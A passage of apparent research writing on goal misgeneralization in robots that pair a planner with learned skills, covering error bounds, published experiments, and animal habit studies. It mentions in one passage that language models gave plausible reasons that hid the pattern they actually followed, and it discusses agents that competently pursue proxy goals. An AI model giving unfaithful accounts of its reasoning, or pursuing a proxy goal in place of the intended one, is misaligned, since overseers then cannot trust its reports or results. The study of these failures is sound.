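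In the bottle example, that last assumption causes the most trouble. In a swapped home, the model predicts oil in the gripper with probability 0.95 when the truth is vinegar with probability 0.95, so e_P is 0.95. Leaving the layout out of the state and averaging over homes lowers e_P to 0.19, but then the outcome of a second fetch no longer depends only on the current state, because the first fetch has already revealed which kind of home this is. The averaged model would treat a systematic error as random and predict that trying again will help.

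### Why the bound stops being informative

If a skill is certain to end in the wrong state, e_P is 1. With no reward error, the bound is then g · V_max / (1 − g), which is more than V_max whenever g is above one half. Every value lies between 0 and V_max, so the error can't exceed V_max anyway, and a bound above V_max is uninformative. With γ = 0.99, for example, a skill lasting 22 steps has a g of about 0.8, which makes the bound about four times V_max.

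*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains the excess. The standard proof adds the same error at every step, even after all the probability has been misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and true distributions of states. If each step preserves at least 1 − e_P of the overlap, then at least (1 − e_P)ᵗ remains after t steps, and the overlap can never fall below zero.

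Their result is for single actions, but it carries over if every skill has the same discount g. With no reward error, and with V_max equal to the largest reward per call divided by 1 − g, it becomes

Δ ≤ V_max · g · e_P / (1 − g + g · e_P)

The table compares the two bounds for g = 0.8, as multiples of V_max.

| End-state error e_P | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
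| 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

For small errors, the bounds nearly agree. For a skill that pursues a proxy, the new bound at least gives a possible error, though it still allows the planner to be wrong about most of the value. No better bound exists under the same assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this with a world of two states, where the agent receives a reward at every step in one state and nothing in the other. In one model, the agent stays in the rewarding state forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the state with no reward, so the worst case is an error that no later step can repair.

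These bounds apply to the error in a plan's estimated value, not to the loss from choosing that plan. Suppose the robot could instead ask someone to hand it the oil, a plan that works 75% of the time. The planner still chooses to fetch the bottle because it estimates that plan's success rate at 85.7%, when the true rate is 68.6%. The estimate is off by 17.1 percentage points, but the choice lowers the success rate by only 6.4 points. If there were no alternative plan, the error would cause no loss. In general, the loss can be up to twice the largest estimation error, because the planner may overestimate the plan it chooses and underestimate the best one.

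### How published bounds for options differ

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, give a bound with almost the same form:

(√ε_R + γ · V_max · √ε_T) / (1 − γ)

Here √ε_R limits the reward error, and √ε_T limits the L1 distance between the predicted and true end states, which is twice the total variation. The proof replaces the discount over a whole skill with the discount for one step, so the skill's duration drops out. If the error is certain to occur and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times V_max. Keeping the 22-step duration reduces this to about 8, and using total variation instead of L1 distance reduces it to the 4 found above.

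Their paper is more useful for the condition it sets on a planner's simplified description of the world, which must be enough to predict whether each skill can start and where it will end. A planner could safely leave out which side the bottle is on if the skill really looks for oil, but not if the skill goes by location. Which details are safe to ignore therefore depends on what the skill pursues, and a designer who trusts the skill's name may remove the detail that predicts its mistakes.

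Khetarpal and colleagues use "intents" to describe what options are supposed to do. Their main bound does account for duration, through the largest expected discount, but it also has the number of states as a factor, which makes it useless for a robot whose states are camera images. A second theorem covers models learned from data and adds a term for estimation error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of samples n grows. The term for the mismatch between intended and actual results stays the same, so collecting more runs can't make up for a skill that does something other than what its intent describes.

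Lobel and Parr also treat a case that is closer to a faulty skill than to a faulty model. They compare a plan built from ideal options with the same plan after an approximate option has replaced each ideal one, such as "take the left bottle" in place of "take the oil". If ε_T is the largest difference in the discounted probability of any single end state, and ε_R the largest difference in reward, the loss is at most

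R_max / (1 − γ) − (R_max − ε_R) / (1 − γ + (|S| − 1) ε_T)

where |S| is the number of states and R_max the largest reward. An earlier bound for the same case, (ε_R + |S| · ε_T · R_max) / (1 − γ)², can grow without limit as states are added.

| Bound | Takes account of skill duration | Grows with the number of states | Can exceed the largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bound derived above | Yes | No | Yes |
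| Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris | No | No | Yes |
| Khetarpal and colleagues, main theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lobel and Parr, approximate options | No | Yes, up to a limit | No |

All four use the size of the largest error but not its content. Getting vinegar instead of oil gives the same e_P as getting a different but equally good bottle of oil, if the planner's states distinguish the two bottles of oil. Finding out whether an error matters requires following the particular wrong result through the remaining steps.

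## What happens in robots that combine a planner with learned skills

Few experiments have tracked how a skill's wrong result affects the rest of a working robot's plan, but several have put a planner above learned skills and then changed one part at a time. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation* (Schakkal, Zandonati and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple system of this kind, in which a humanoid robot moves a bag from one table to another. The planner, a vision-language model, receives a picture of the scene, the task, and a list of skills with written preconditions and effects. The listed effects of "pick" are that the robot is holding the object up and that the object is no longer on the surface. The planner writes out a sequence of skills, and a learned policy carries out the first one. About once a second, another vision-language model judges from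 a short video clip whether the skill has finished. The next skill starts only after this model judges that the current one is complete.

Tested separately, the pick skill worked in 27 of 30 trials and the place skill in 25 of 30. If their failures were independent, both would work 75% of the time, which is close to the full system's success rate of 73% (29 of 40 trials). The skills caused the most failures, mainly by missing bags in positions that training hadn't covered. The monitor caused the next most, by sometimes reporting success too early, and the planner caused the fewest. Schakkal and colleagues give no counts for these causes. Because the robot had only a bag to fetch, the trials were also unlikely to reveal whether a skill had learned the wrong goal.

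Other systems plan again after every command. In the loop that Hu and colleagues studied, the planner receives the current camera images, a text description of the scene and a record of recent steps. It then writes one command that should take the VLA no more than ten seconds to carry out. When the stopping rule returns control, the planner checks the scene again and may detect that the robot is holding the wrong object.

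### Planner, skill and stopping rule

Hu and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran most of their tests on a simulated two-armed robot at a table. They used three kinds of task: moving one object, moving several, and following indirect instructions such as "put the sourest fruit in the bowl". There were five tasks of each kind, with 200 trials per task. Their standard system used a mid-sized planner (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that reasons before answering, the larger of two VLAs, and an eight-second timer. The table shows the success rate when they changed one part of this system.

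| Part | Version | One object | Several objects | Indirect instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard system | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner | Same size, no reasoning | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Planner | Smallest, no reasoning | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner | Smallest, with reasoning | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner | Largest, with reasoning | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| VLA | Smaller | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
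| VLA | Smaller, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Stopping rule | Planner's own time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Stopping rule | Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

Reasoning helped on every kind of task, but a larger planner was not consistently better. The choice of VLA mattered more. The worst one had received extra training on demonstrations from the same simulator as the tests. After that training, its success on tasks with several objects fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. Its success rate with one object also fell, but if a task with several objects simply needed two successes in a row, that would explain a fall only from about 40% to 30%. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to poorer instruction following, which matters because a planner may word the same command in several ways.

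They found a similar effect with a different planner and π0.5 on tasks adapted from LIBERO. The planner had to work out, for example, that "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" meant the ketchup and then command the arm to fetch it. The system succeeded 73.3% of the time with the ordinary π0.5, but only 32.0% after they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to others. This resembles the robots that kept fetching their original target, except that this system had a planner, which could not make up for the problem. The results don't include which objects the arm took, so they don't show how often it pursued its old goal.

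The success detector was the best stopping rule except on tasks with one object, where the choice of rule made little difference. It had the unusual advantage of reading from the simulator which objects were touching. It counted an object as picked up only if that object touched the gripper and not the table, so it would have rejected a pickup of vinegar instead of oil. A detector that has only camera images must identify the bottle from them.

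Hu and colleagues also corrupted the detector's answers at random. Errors in 10% of cases did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false reports of success reduced performance drastically, while false reports of failure had a moderate effect, because a later check usually corrected them. A single false report of success ends a command early, and at a 30% error rate, five checks on an unfinished skill have an 83% chance of producing at least one. Because the errors were random, the test does not cover a detector that relies on the same proxy as the skill.

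Giving the planner a short summary of what the VLA had managed in ten earlier attempts at the same task raised the success rate with several objects from 52.4% to 60.0%. A longer history of the current attempt did not help. The summary is a rough option model in words, and it covers only the layouts in those ten attempts.

### A near-perfect skill and a near-perfect planner

Hu and colleagues tested whether better skills would make the planner less important by replacing the VLA with a hand-written program that could read the simulator's state. The program carried out almost any suitable command correctly if it recognized the verb and the nouns, and otherwise did nothing. On a set of difficult multi-step tasks, the full system succeeded about 95% of the time. When the planner lacked the scene description, the memory, or several such parts at once, success could fall to nearly zero.

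This skill could not fetch vinegar when the planner specified oil, so nearly all the remaining failures came from the planner's commands. Some of those commands may have been sensible but worded in a way the program didn't recognize, which would overstate the planner's share of the failures. A learned VLA would at least have attempted some action in response to them.

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 simulated tabletop tasks that each require one to ten pick-and-place steps, includes roughly the reverse experiment. One system gives a learned policy the correct steps from the simulator and uses the simulator's record to decide when each step is complete. It therefore has almost no planning or checking errors, yet it completed only 29.6% of the tasks. The same policies completed 85.4% of single-step tasks without a planner. The best systems with a real planner and a learned policy completed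 about 25% of the tasks, already close to 29.6%, so better planning alone could have added little.

The two experiments show that either the planner or the learned skills can make a task fail even when the other works almost perfectly. They do not show which matters more in general, since the tasks, robots and skills all differed.

### Asking for a screw and getting corn

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest published example of a planner hampered by a skill that acts on the wrong object. A real robot arm had to put a screw on a plate, with a corn cob and a mushroom also on the table. The planner, Gemini 3.0, could issue only commands that named an object and an action.

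| Attempt | Planner's command | What the arm picked up | Planner's next command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grasp the screw | Corn | Release the corn |
| 2 | Grasp the screw | Corn | Release the corn |
| 3 | Grasp the screw | Mushroom | Release the mushroom |
| 4 | Grasp the screw | Mushroom | Release the mushroom |

The planner detected the mistake each time, and after the second attempt it wrote that the robot had taken the corn instead of the screw. It could make the robot drop the wrong object, but its only command for getting the right one had just failed. Checking kept the wrong object off the plate, but the plan stalled.

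On this task, the planner with these limited commands averaged 30% progress, while a standard VLA with no planner averaged 60%. Picking up the right object and placing it correctly each counted for half. Across all ten tasks in the experiment, the planner did better, averaging 64% compared with 48% for the VLA alone, so the screw result may be partly chance.

Chen and colleagues had trained their VLA to accept several other styles of command. A planner could tell it to "move left", give the image coordinates of an object to grasp, or combine these with an object's name. To produce the training commands, they used other AI models to label existing robot demonstrations, turning about 38,000 ordinary task labels into nearly 2 million commands. When the planner could choose among most of these styles, progress on the screw task rose to 80% and the average over the ten tasks to 84%.

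In another run, the arm kept reaching for a vegetable instead of the hammer the planner had named. The planner identified this as a recurring mistake and told the arm to move "right and up to the hammer handle". The planner's record of the current attempt was useful here, whereas Hu and colleagues found no such benefit. The record probably helped because this planner could try another kind of command when naming the object didn't work.

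In a further experiment, a person took the planner's place and could change the command at most once every two seconds, too slowly to steer the arm by hand. With every style of command available, the person completed nearly all the tasks. Coordinates worked best for unfamiliar objects, and simple directions for tasks that involved left and right. The arm therefore had most of the physical ability it needed, and much of the difficulty was in selecting the right behaviour with a command.

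The screw is a weaker example of goal misgeneralization than it first appears. Its name did not occur in the robot demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues say that the VLA failed to recognize the screw. The arm grasped competently, but the VLA may never have learned what "screw" referred to, so no known proxy accompanied the screw in training. The consequences are the same for the planner, which requests one object and repeatedly receives another.

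They mention another failure that is a better candidate for a learned proxy. After placing an object correctly, the arm sometimes picked it up again when the planner had moved on to the next step. They suggest bias in the training data as a possible cause. Telling the arm to move away without grasping might have prevented this, but the planners had difficulty finding that strategy.

### An executor that ignores the plan's endpoint

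A more precise command helps only if the skill uses it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted π0.5 so that a planner produces a series of waypoints. Each waypoint specifies where the arm should end up, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and how many steps the movement should take. An executor then generates the movement, but it also receives the camera images and the written instruction.

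To measure how much a waypoint influences the movement, they changed the waypoint and held everything else fixed, including the random noise from which the executor starts. They compared the resulting change with the change caused by drawing new noise. This ratio is the sensitivity:

S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

Here π is the movement the executor produces, q is the endpoint, δ is the change made to it, and ε and ε′ are two draws of noise. A sensitivity of 100% means that the change in the waypoint matters as much as a new draw of noise. The second measure, utility, is the loss of task success when the endpoints are missing:

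U = success rate with the full plan − success rate with the endpoints erased

The researchers erased a movement's endpoint by replacing it with the arm's position at the start of that movement, so following the plan would in effect have kept the arm where it was.

| Change to the executor's input | Change in movement, relative to new noise |
|---|---|
| Endpoint erased | 0.6% |
| Duration increased by four steps | 19% |
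| Instruction swapped | 158% |
| Main camera image swapped | 281% |

Erasing every endpoint from the plan left the success rate at 91.0% in 500 trials on LIBERO-Long, so U was zero. The executor still had the plan's gripper commands and durations, but it worked out where to go from the scene and the instruction, the same two sources that supply the shortcuts described earlier.

A skill can be highly sensitive to its plan and still use it poorly. When Xie and colleagues fed the endpoint directly into every layer of the executor, sensitivity rose to 348% and utility to 14 percentage points, but success fell to 15%. The arm relied so heavily on the endpoint that it made too little use of the images. A more restrained version, normalized goal modulation, had a sensitivity of 42.6%, a utility of 7.4 percentage points and a success rate of 96.2%.

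In this test, the scene and instruction were enough to identify the correct movement, so ignoring the endpoint did not hurt performance. If the oil had moved and the planner had sent the arm to its new place, the same executor might well have gone to the old one. This is an inference, because the experiment erased endpoints but did not redirect the arm to another object. Xie and colleagues built this system for their study and trained each version only once, so their results don't establish how often other robots ignore their plans.

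### Wrong goals and inability in the failure counts

*LADDER* has the most detailed published analysis of failures in combined systems, but it doesn't show how many come from skills that pursue the wrong goal and how many from skills that can't do what the planner asks. It assigns each unfinished step one of twelve physical causes, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, and separately identifies steps lost through a planner's or checker's decision. None of the twelve causes is "took a different object". If the planner asks for a carrot and the arm takes a spoon, the analysis can record only that the carrot was "never touched", which is also the label when the arm wanders without reaching anything.

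Some other causes are more informative. Putting an object in the wrong container or picking up one that was already in place looks like competent pursuit of the wrong outcome, while losing grip or knocking something over looks more like inability. The table groups causes this way for RoboLab-Long, one part of the benchmark, where the skill was a version of π0.5. Each figure is a percentage of all the steps in the tasks. VoLo is a planner that checks progress and revises its plan. The last column shows results for the system that uses the simulator's correct steps and success checks.

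| Why the step was unfinished | π0.5 alone | With VoLo | Correct steps and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong container, or picked up again | 15.6% | 8.9% | 6.4% |
| Missed, dropped, knocked over or similar | 9.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Object never touched | 18.4% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Set aside, never started, or lost through another planning or checking decision | 0% | 7.0% | 20.0% |
| Total unfinished | 43.4% | 38.0% | 36.7% |

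In the last column, about 17% of the unfinished steps look like wrong-goal failures and 22% like inability. The remaining 61% could be either. Most of these are steps the system set aside after a long unsuccessful attempt, or never started because an earlier step used up the time. One skill that keeps fetching the wrong object can therefore cause several failures that appear under other headings.

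Even the first row is only approximate. With no planner, π0.5 received the whole instruction at once and put the object in the wrong container in 15.4% of steps, perhaps because it confused the parts of a long instruction. Under VoLo, which gave it one step at a time, the figure was 4.2%. The rate of picking up finished objects rose from 0.2% without a planner to about 5% with one. This matches what Chen and colleagues noticed, although in tasks with identical objects the arm may have taken the wrong copy. On the benchmark's other two parts, most objects labelled as misplaced were on the correct destination but had not received credit, so the same grouping would be misleading there.

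The qualitative evidence from *LADDER* suggests that in many of the unclear cases, the learned policies were unable to complete the step. Videos show them spending much of their time moving aimlessly or trying to reach the target. The camera-based success detector in one of its systems was right 88.6% of the time when it reported that a step was complete, but it recognized only 61.8% of completed steps.

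Published categories often make the distinction difficult in other ways:

- *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) uses labels such as "grasp instability", "repetition loops" and "state mismatch", which don't show what the robot was trying to reach.
- In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026), eight robotics experts labelled videos of failures. They recorded confusion between objects separately from failed grasps, which were the most common problem. But their "placement failure" covers both finding no suitable place for an object and putting it in the wrong one.
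- *FailPoint-X* (2026) has a separate label for the wrong object, which applies to 30.2% of its 629 failures. Another 31.0% are wrong placements. The collection follows fixed quotas, so these figures don't show how common either mistake is.
- *TiPToP* (2026) traces each failure to a component of a robot that has a planner but no VLA. Of 55 failures in 173 trials, 31 involved grasping and 6 came from a vision-language model that misidentified or mislocated objects. Since that model locates the objects for the planner, an error there can send a well-functioning arm to the wrong place.

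To count wrong goals separately from inability, researchers would need to record which object the planner's command specified and which object the gripper held at the same moment. *LADDER* already logs object positions, the gripper's state and the commands of many planners, so researchers could probably do much of this counting without running the robots again.

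## When the planner itself has learned the wrong goal

Comparing each command with the object in the gripper would reveal a skill that fetches the wrong object. But if the planner commands the wrong object and the skill fetches it, the two match and the comparison would miss the error.

Suppose a kitchen robot's planner has trained only on fried dishes. Every successful plan put oil in the pan, so the planner may have learned to aim for "oil in the pan" instead of the dish ordered. When someone asks for a boiled egg, the planner calls for oil, the fetching skill finds the right bottle wherever it stands, and the pouring skill pours some into the pan. Each skill's realized effect matches its nominal effect, but the person gets a fried egg instead of a boiled one. This is still goal misgeneralization, but the fault is in the planner's choice of subgoals, the intermediate outcomes it picks for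 its skills to bring about.

### Surplus keys and useless shields

In the Keys and Chests experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. Picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode on this while a chest stayed shut.

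Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests.

Collecting extra keys reduces the agent's reward mostly by delaying it. Suppose a maze has six keys and three chests, each pickup or opening takes 10 steps, and a reward loses 1% of its value per step. An agent that alternates between keys and chests opens the chests at steps 20, 40 and 60, for a discounted total of 2.03. If it collects all the remaining keys before the last chest, it opens that chest at step 90 and the total falls to 1.89, about 7% less. The loss is much larger if the agent never opens the last chest.

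Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in Monster Gridworld, where an agent gathered shields even after it had destroyed the monsters. The agent gained 1 point for an apple, lost 1 point for colliding with a monster, and got nothing for a shield itself. They describe a range of goals that would all have worked in the short training episodes, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. The agent's behaviour fell between these extremes. Its training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart, since it received rewards for apples and never for shields. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer episodes picked up shields about as often as a randomly moving agent.

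Neither of these agents had a planner. Each was a single network that turned its view of the game directly into moves, so deciding to get a key was not separate from getting it. Both agents moved competently towards things that were no longer useful. A planner that chose the wrong subgoals could produce this behaviour, but so could a planner that correctly calls "open the chests" and a faulty skill that collects every key first. To tell which is at fault, an experimenter needs an agent whose planner sends commands to a separate skill, so that one can be changed without changing the other.

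### Better predictions and worse results

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the result of each action, and a reward model scores the predicted states. The agent compares possible sequences of actions and follows one with a high score. Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent may become more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

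For example, suppose the robot can plan to boil the egg or to fry it. Its transition model predicts both results correctly with probability q and otherwise swaps them. The robot boils the egg with probability q if its reward model is correct, but with probability 1 − q if its reward model favours oil, because it then boils the egg only when its predictions are wrong.

| Chance that the predictions are right | Egg boiled, correct reward model | Egg boiled, biased reward model |
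|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ngo and colleagues present this as an argument, not an experimental result. The effect may be less stark than in the table, because a biased reward model may agree with the intended goal in most situations, and better predictions would still help in those.

Better predictions help when a skill is at fault, because they let the planner work around that skill. But when the planner has the wrong goal, better predictions and more reliable skills can both make things worse. If the pouring skill were clumsy and often missed the pan, the person would be more likely to get the boiled egg.

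### Impossible subgoals and wrong subgoals

Some planners use a learned generator to propose subgoals. The generator may propose states that the agent can't reach, and the planner can then build a whole route through them. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in a game where an agent crosses a field of lava traps, finds a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster. Some proposed states were permanently impossible because they didn't exist in the game, such as a field with no agent in it. Others were only temporarily impossible. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so once it has the sword it can't return to a state without one. The generator in one planner produced permanently impossible states about 3% of the time and temporarily impossible ones about 5% of the time.

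Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator, a network that learns how many steps the agent will need to reach a proposed target g. After each move from state s to state s′, it updates its estimate D by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ meets the target g and infinite if the episode ends at s′ without meeting it. For an impossible target, repeated updates keep raising the estimate, so the planner can reject the target.

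The evaluator also needs suitable training examples. A common method, hindsight relabelling, treats a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target all along, so the evaluator sees only targets that the agent reached. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew a quarter of the training targets from the generator's proposals and another quarter from the agent's experience of the same task in any episode. In tests with two existing planners that choose subgoals, the evaluator made both less likely to pursue impossible targets and more successful on unfamiliar levels.

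The evaluator assesses only whether the agent can reach a target, not whether it should. Zhao (2025) argues in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that rejecting infeasible targets also reduces goal misgeneralization, because the planner is less likely to favour problematic targets. That is plausible for wrong targets that are unreachable, but the evaluator would still accept wrong targets that are easy to reach, such as oil in the pan or the surplus keys.

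An evaluator of this kind might help more with a faulty skill. Zhao and colleagues define feasibility for a particular policy, so a target can be infeasible just because that policy will never reach it. If the bottles have changed places, "oil in hand" is infeasible for a skill that always takes the left bottle, and a well-trained evaluator would reject that target. But the evaluator would have to distinguish oil from vinegar, and it would need experience of kitchens with different layouts, which the skill lacked.

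### Tests that tell the two faults apart

The definitions lead to different predictions about the effect of changing one part of the system. The table covers the case where the agent has only one fault, the situation exposes that fault, and the planner treats each skill's name as an accurate description of what the skill does.

| Intervention | A skill has the wrong goal | The planner has the wrong goal |
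|---|---|---|
| Substitute a skill that achieves its nominal effect | The result becomes correct | The result stays wrong |
| Tell the planner the skill's realized effect | The planner looks for another way to do the task | The planner keeps pursuing the wrong goal, by another route if necessary |
| Change the overall task | The error recurs in tasks that use the skill and disappears from those that don't | The same unwanted subgoal recurs in different tasks, even with different skills |
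| Read the plan | The subgoals suit the task | At least one subgoal is wrong or unnecessary |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. After a scripted skill replaces the learned one, as in Hu and colleagues' work, the remaining bad commands can come from either missing information or a wrong goal. A planner that learns what a skill actually does may also continue as before because it has no alternative, like the one that kept requesting a screw.

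Changing the task is often the easiest way to test whether the fault is in the planner or in a skill. If someone orders a boiled egg, a salad and a bowl of porridge, and the robot starts each by pouring oil into a pan, the fault is probably in the planner. If the robot brings vinegar only when a plan calls for oil, the fault is more likely in the fetching skill.

Reading the plan takes even less work, but it can't reveal a faulty skill. A plan log lists the commands and perhaps the effects the planner predicts. The planner writes these before the skill runs, using the skill's name, so they stay the same whatever the arm then picks up. For a fried egg, "fetch the oil, pour the oil, add the egg" is a good plan even if the robot poured vinegar. To find the error, a reviewer needs a record of what happened, such as a camera image of the bottle. But when the planner is at fault and includes "pour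 the oil" in a plan for a boiled egg, anyone who knows how to boil an egg can see the mistake in the log.

A planner's mistake can be hard to spot. If a maze has three chests, a log that begins with commands to collect three keys looks sensible, and only the command to collect a fourth suggests a problem. Some planners express subgoals as lists of numbers that people can't read. A planner's written reasons can also be misleading. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models saw examples where the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" when it was wrong and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. A planner's commands are better evidence than the reasons it gives for them, because the commands are what the skills received.

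### A planner that has learned to compensate

A planner that learns by trial and error alongside a faulty skill may learn to choose skills by their results rather than their names. In a hypothetical case, "pick up the oil" always takes the left bottle and "pick up the vinegar" always takes the right one. The planner can't see the bottles, and in 80% of its training homes the oil is on the right. When someone wants oil, commanding "pick up the oil" succeeds in 20% of the homes and commanding "pick up the vinegar" succeeds in 80%, so the planner learns to command "pick up the vinegar".

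The developers then install skills that identify each bottle correctly. The table shows how often a person who asks for oil gets it.

| Planner | Faulty skills | Correct skills |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the names literally | 20% | 100% |
| Trained with the faulty skills | 80% | 0% |

Repairing the skills has made the trained planner fail every time, but its goal may have been right all along. It may have learned that the command "pick up the vinegar" fetches the oil, which was true until the developers changed the skills. The tests above would still suggest that the planner has the wrong goal, because the skills are now correct, the result is wrong, and the log shows "pick up the vinegar" when someone has asked for oil.

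To test whether the planner has learned the wrong goal, the developers could let it learn what the new skills do. If it plans with an explicit option model and its goal is to deliver oil, it should switch to "pick up the oil" as soon as the model is correct. If training has made it value holding vinegar, it will keep requesting vinegar. If the planner is itself a cached policy, there may be no such distinction, because nothing in the network separates a belief about a command from a preference for it. Such a planner would have to relearn its commands through new rewards either way.

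In a fair substitution test, the developer therefore has to update the planner's beliefs along with the skill. Otherwise, the developer could conclude that the new skill is worse and put the old one back.

### When no skill can reach the intended outcome

Suppose the vinegar is open, but the oil bottle has a cap that none of the robot's skills can open. Someone asks for a fried egg, and the fetching skill, which chooses bottles by location, brings the vinegar. The robot could not have fried the egg even if it had fetched the oil. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal, so this is a capability failure for the robot as a whole.

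The fetching skill has a narrower intended outcome, getting the oil into the gripper. If a little tuning would make it do that, the skill by itself meets the definition of goal misgeneralization. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different systems with different tasks. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require capability, so it could also apply to the whole robot if the robot's behaviour looked goal-directed enough.

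Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization also depends on what kind of tuning is allowed. Shah and colleagues assume that their flight-booking assistant, which scores flights by cost, stops and night travel, can be tuned quickly by changing its three weights. It is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that. Now suppose a robot's testers may only reword the planner's instructions. If rewording doesn't change what the fetching skill does, the robot is incapable of getting the oil. If the testers may also retrain the skill briefly, the robot may be capable of getting it, and the same grasp would then count as goal misgeneralization instead of a capability failure. Anyone who applies the definition to an agent with several parts should therefore state which parts may be tuned.

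A missing skill can also make it hard to judge the planner. An agent that collects keys but can't open chests might value keys for their own sake, or it might be preparing as well as it can for a step it can't carry out. If it were given a working skill for opening chests and still collected more keys than it could use, it would be much more likely that it values keys for their own sake.

### Choosing a sequence and carrying it out

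Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether an animal is choosing an action for its outcome or just repeating it. Their main test is outcome devaluation. A rat might learn to press a lever for food and then eat so much of that food that it no longer wants any. The experimenters then check whether it still presses the lever, usually without delivering food, so that the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings something it no longer wants. A second test changes the relationship between the action and its outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed if it responds to both kinds of change. Devaluation is rather like changing a robot's overall task, while the second test is more like changing what one of its skills does.

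If habits are stored sequences, as Balleine and Dezfouli propose, then approaching the lever, pressing it and going to the food tray could become one sequence with practice, which the rat would evaluate only by its final outcome. This would explain why well-practised lever presses often continue after the food is devalued. It also fits evidence they cite that devaluing a whole sequence's outcome can make rats perform that sequence less. If they are right, the rat chooses a sequence based on what it currently wants, but the individual steps within it are insensitive to devaluation.

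Balleine and Dezfouli describe another rat experiment that is harder to interpret. The rats pressed less for a devalued food than for a valued one. But presses followed by a visit to the food tray were less sensitive to devaluation than presses alone, and they made up a larger share of the presses for the devalued food than for the valued one. Balleine and Dezfouli take this as support for the theory because, they argue, the stored sequence had kept more of its value than the single press. But the sequence led to the tray where the devalued food would normally arrive, so one might have expected devaluation to reduce it at least as much. Without an independent way to tell where a sequence begins and ends, the theory can fit either result.

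The same two researchers used their slot-machine task to study both levels in people. In the task, one key press brings up a machine and a second plays it. Each participant completed 270 trials. Each first key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine 30%. Each key on each machine had either a 70% or a 20% chance of winning, which could change from trial to trial.

The informative trials are those in which the less likely machine appears and pays out. Suppose a participant presses the left key, gets the machine that usually follows the right key, and wins. Someone who plans using the task's layout should press the right key next time to return to that machine. Someone who has stored the two key presses as a sequence should repeat both. Dezfouli and Balleine found a mixture of both patterns. After a win, when participants repeated their first press but got a different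 machine, they made the second press faster if they repeated that too. There was no such difference after a loss, so the slower presses weren't simply due to switching keys.

Dezfouli and Balleine then compared two families of mathematical models. In the first, a goal-directed system chooses among single presses and whole sequences of presses. In the second, the model combines planned and habitual values again at each press. The data favoured the first family, with a probability of about 99%. So a participant's second press could be wrong for the machine on the screen even when the first choice aimed at the right result.

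The experiment provides less evidence about the upper level. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that people might have chosen sequences by predicting their outcomes, or only because those sequences had been rewarded before, in which case the choice of sequence would itself be cached. They suggest adding a third choice to the task to help distinguish these possibilities.

Rats doing a similar task at first tended to repeat whichever action came just before the reward. With more training, they began to repeat the first action of a rewarded pair. *Learning the structure of the world* explains that this could mean they had either learned how the two stages were connected or stored pairs of actions as sequences. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenters added sessions in which the first action sometimes led to the other second stage. According to Balleine and Dezfouli, the rats had learned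 the two-stage structure and had also begun to use sequences.

### The dispute over devaluation tests

Researchers disagree about whether continuing to respond after devaluation shows that an animal is acting from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli warn against this inference. The animal may keep pressing a lever because it is confused, has forgotten what the lever produces, or fails to connect that knowledge with what it now wants. Its behaviour would then come from a faulty goal-directed system, not a habit.

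The disagreement is sharpest over a task in which people press keys for snacks and then eat one of the snacks until they are full. In the original experiment, people who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to reproduce the effect of training. In two of them, most participants kept responding after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

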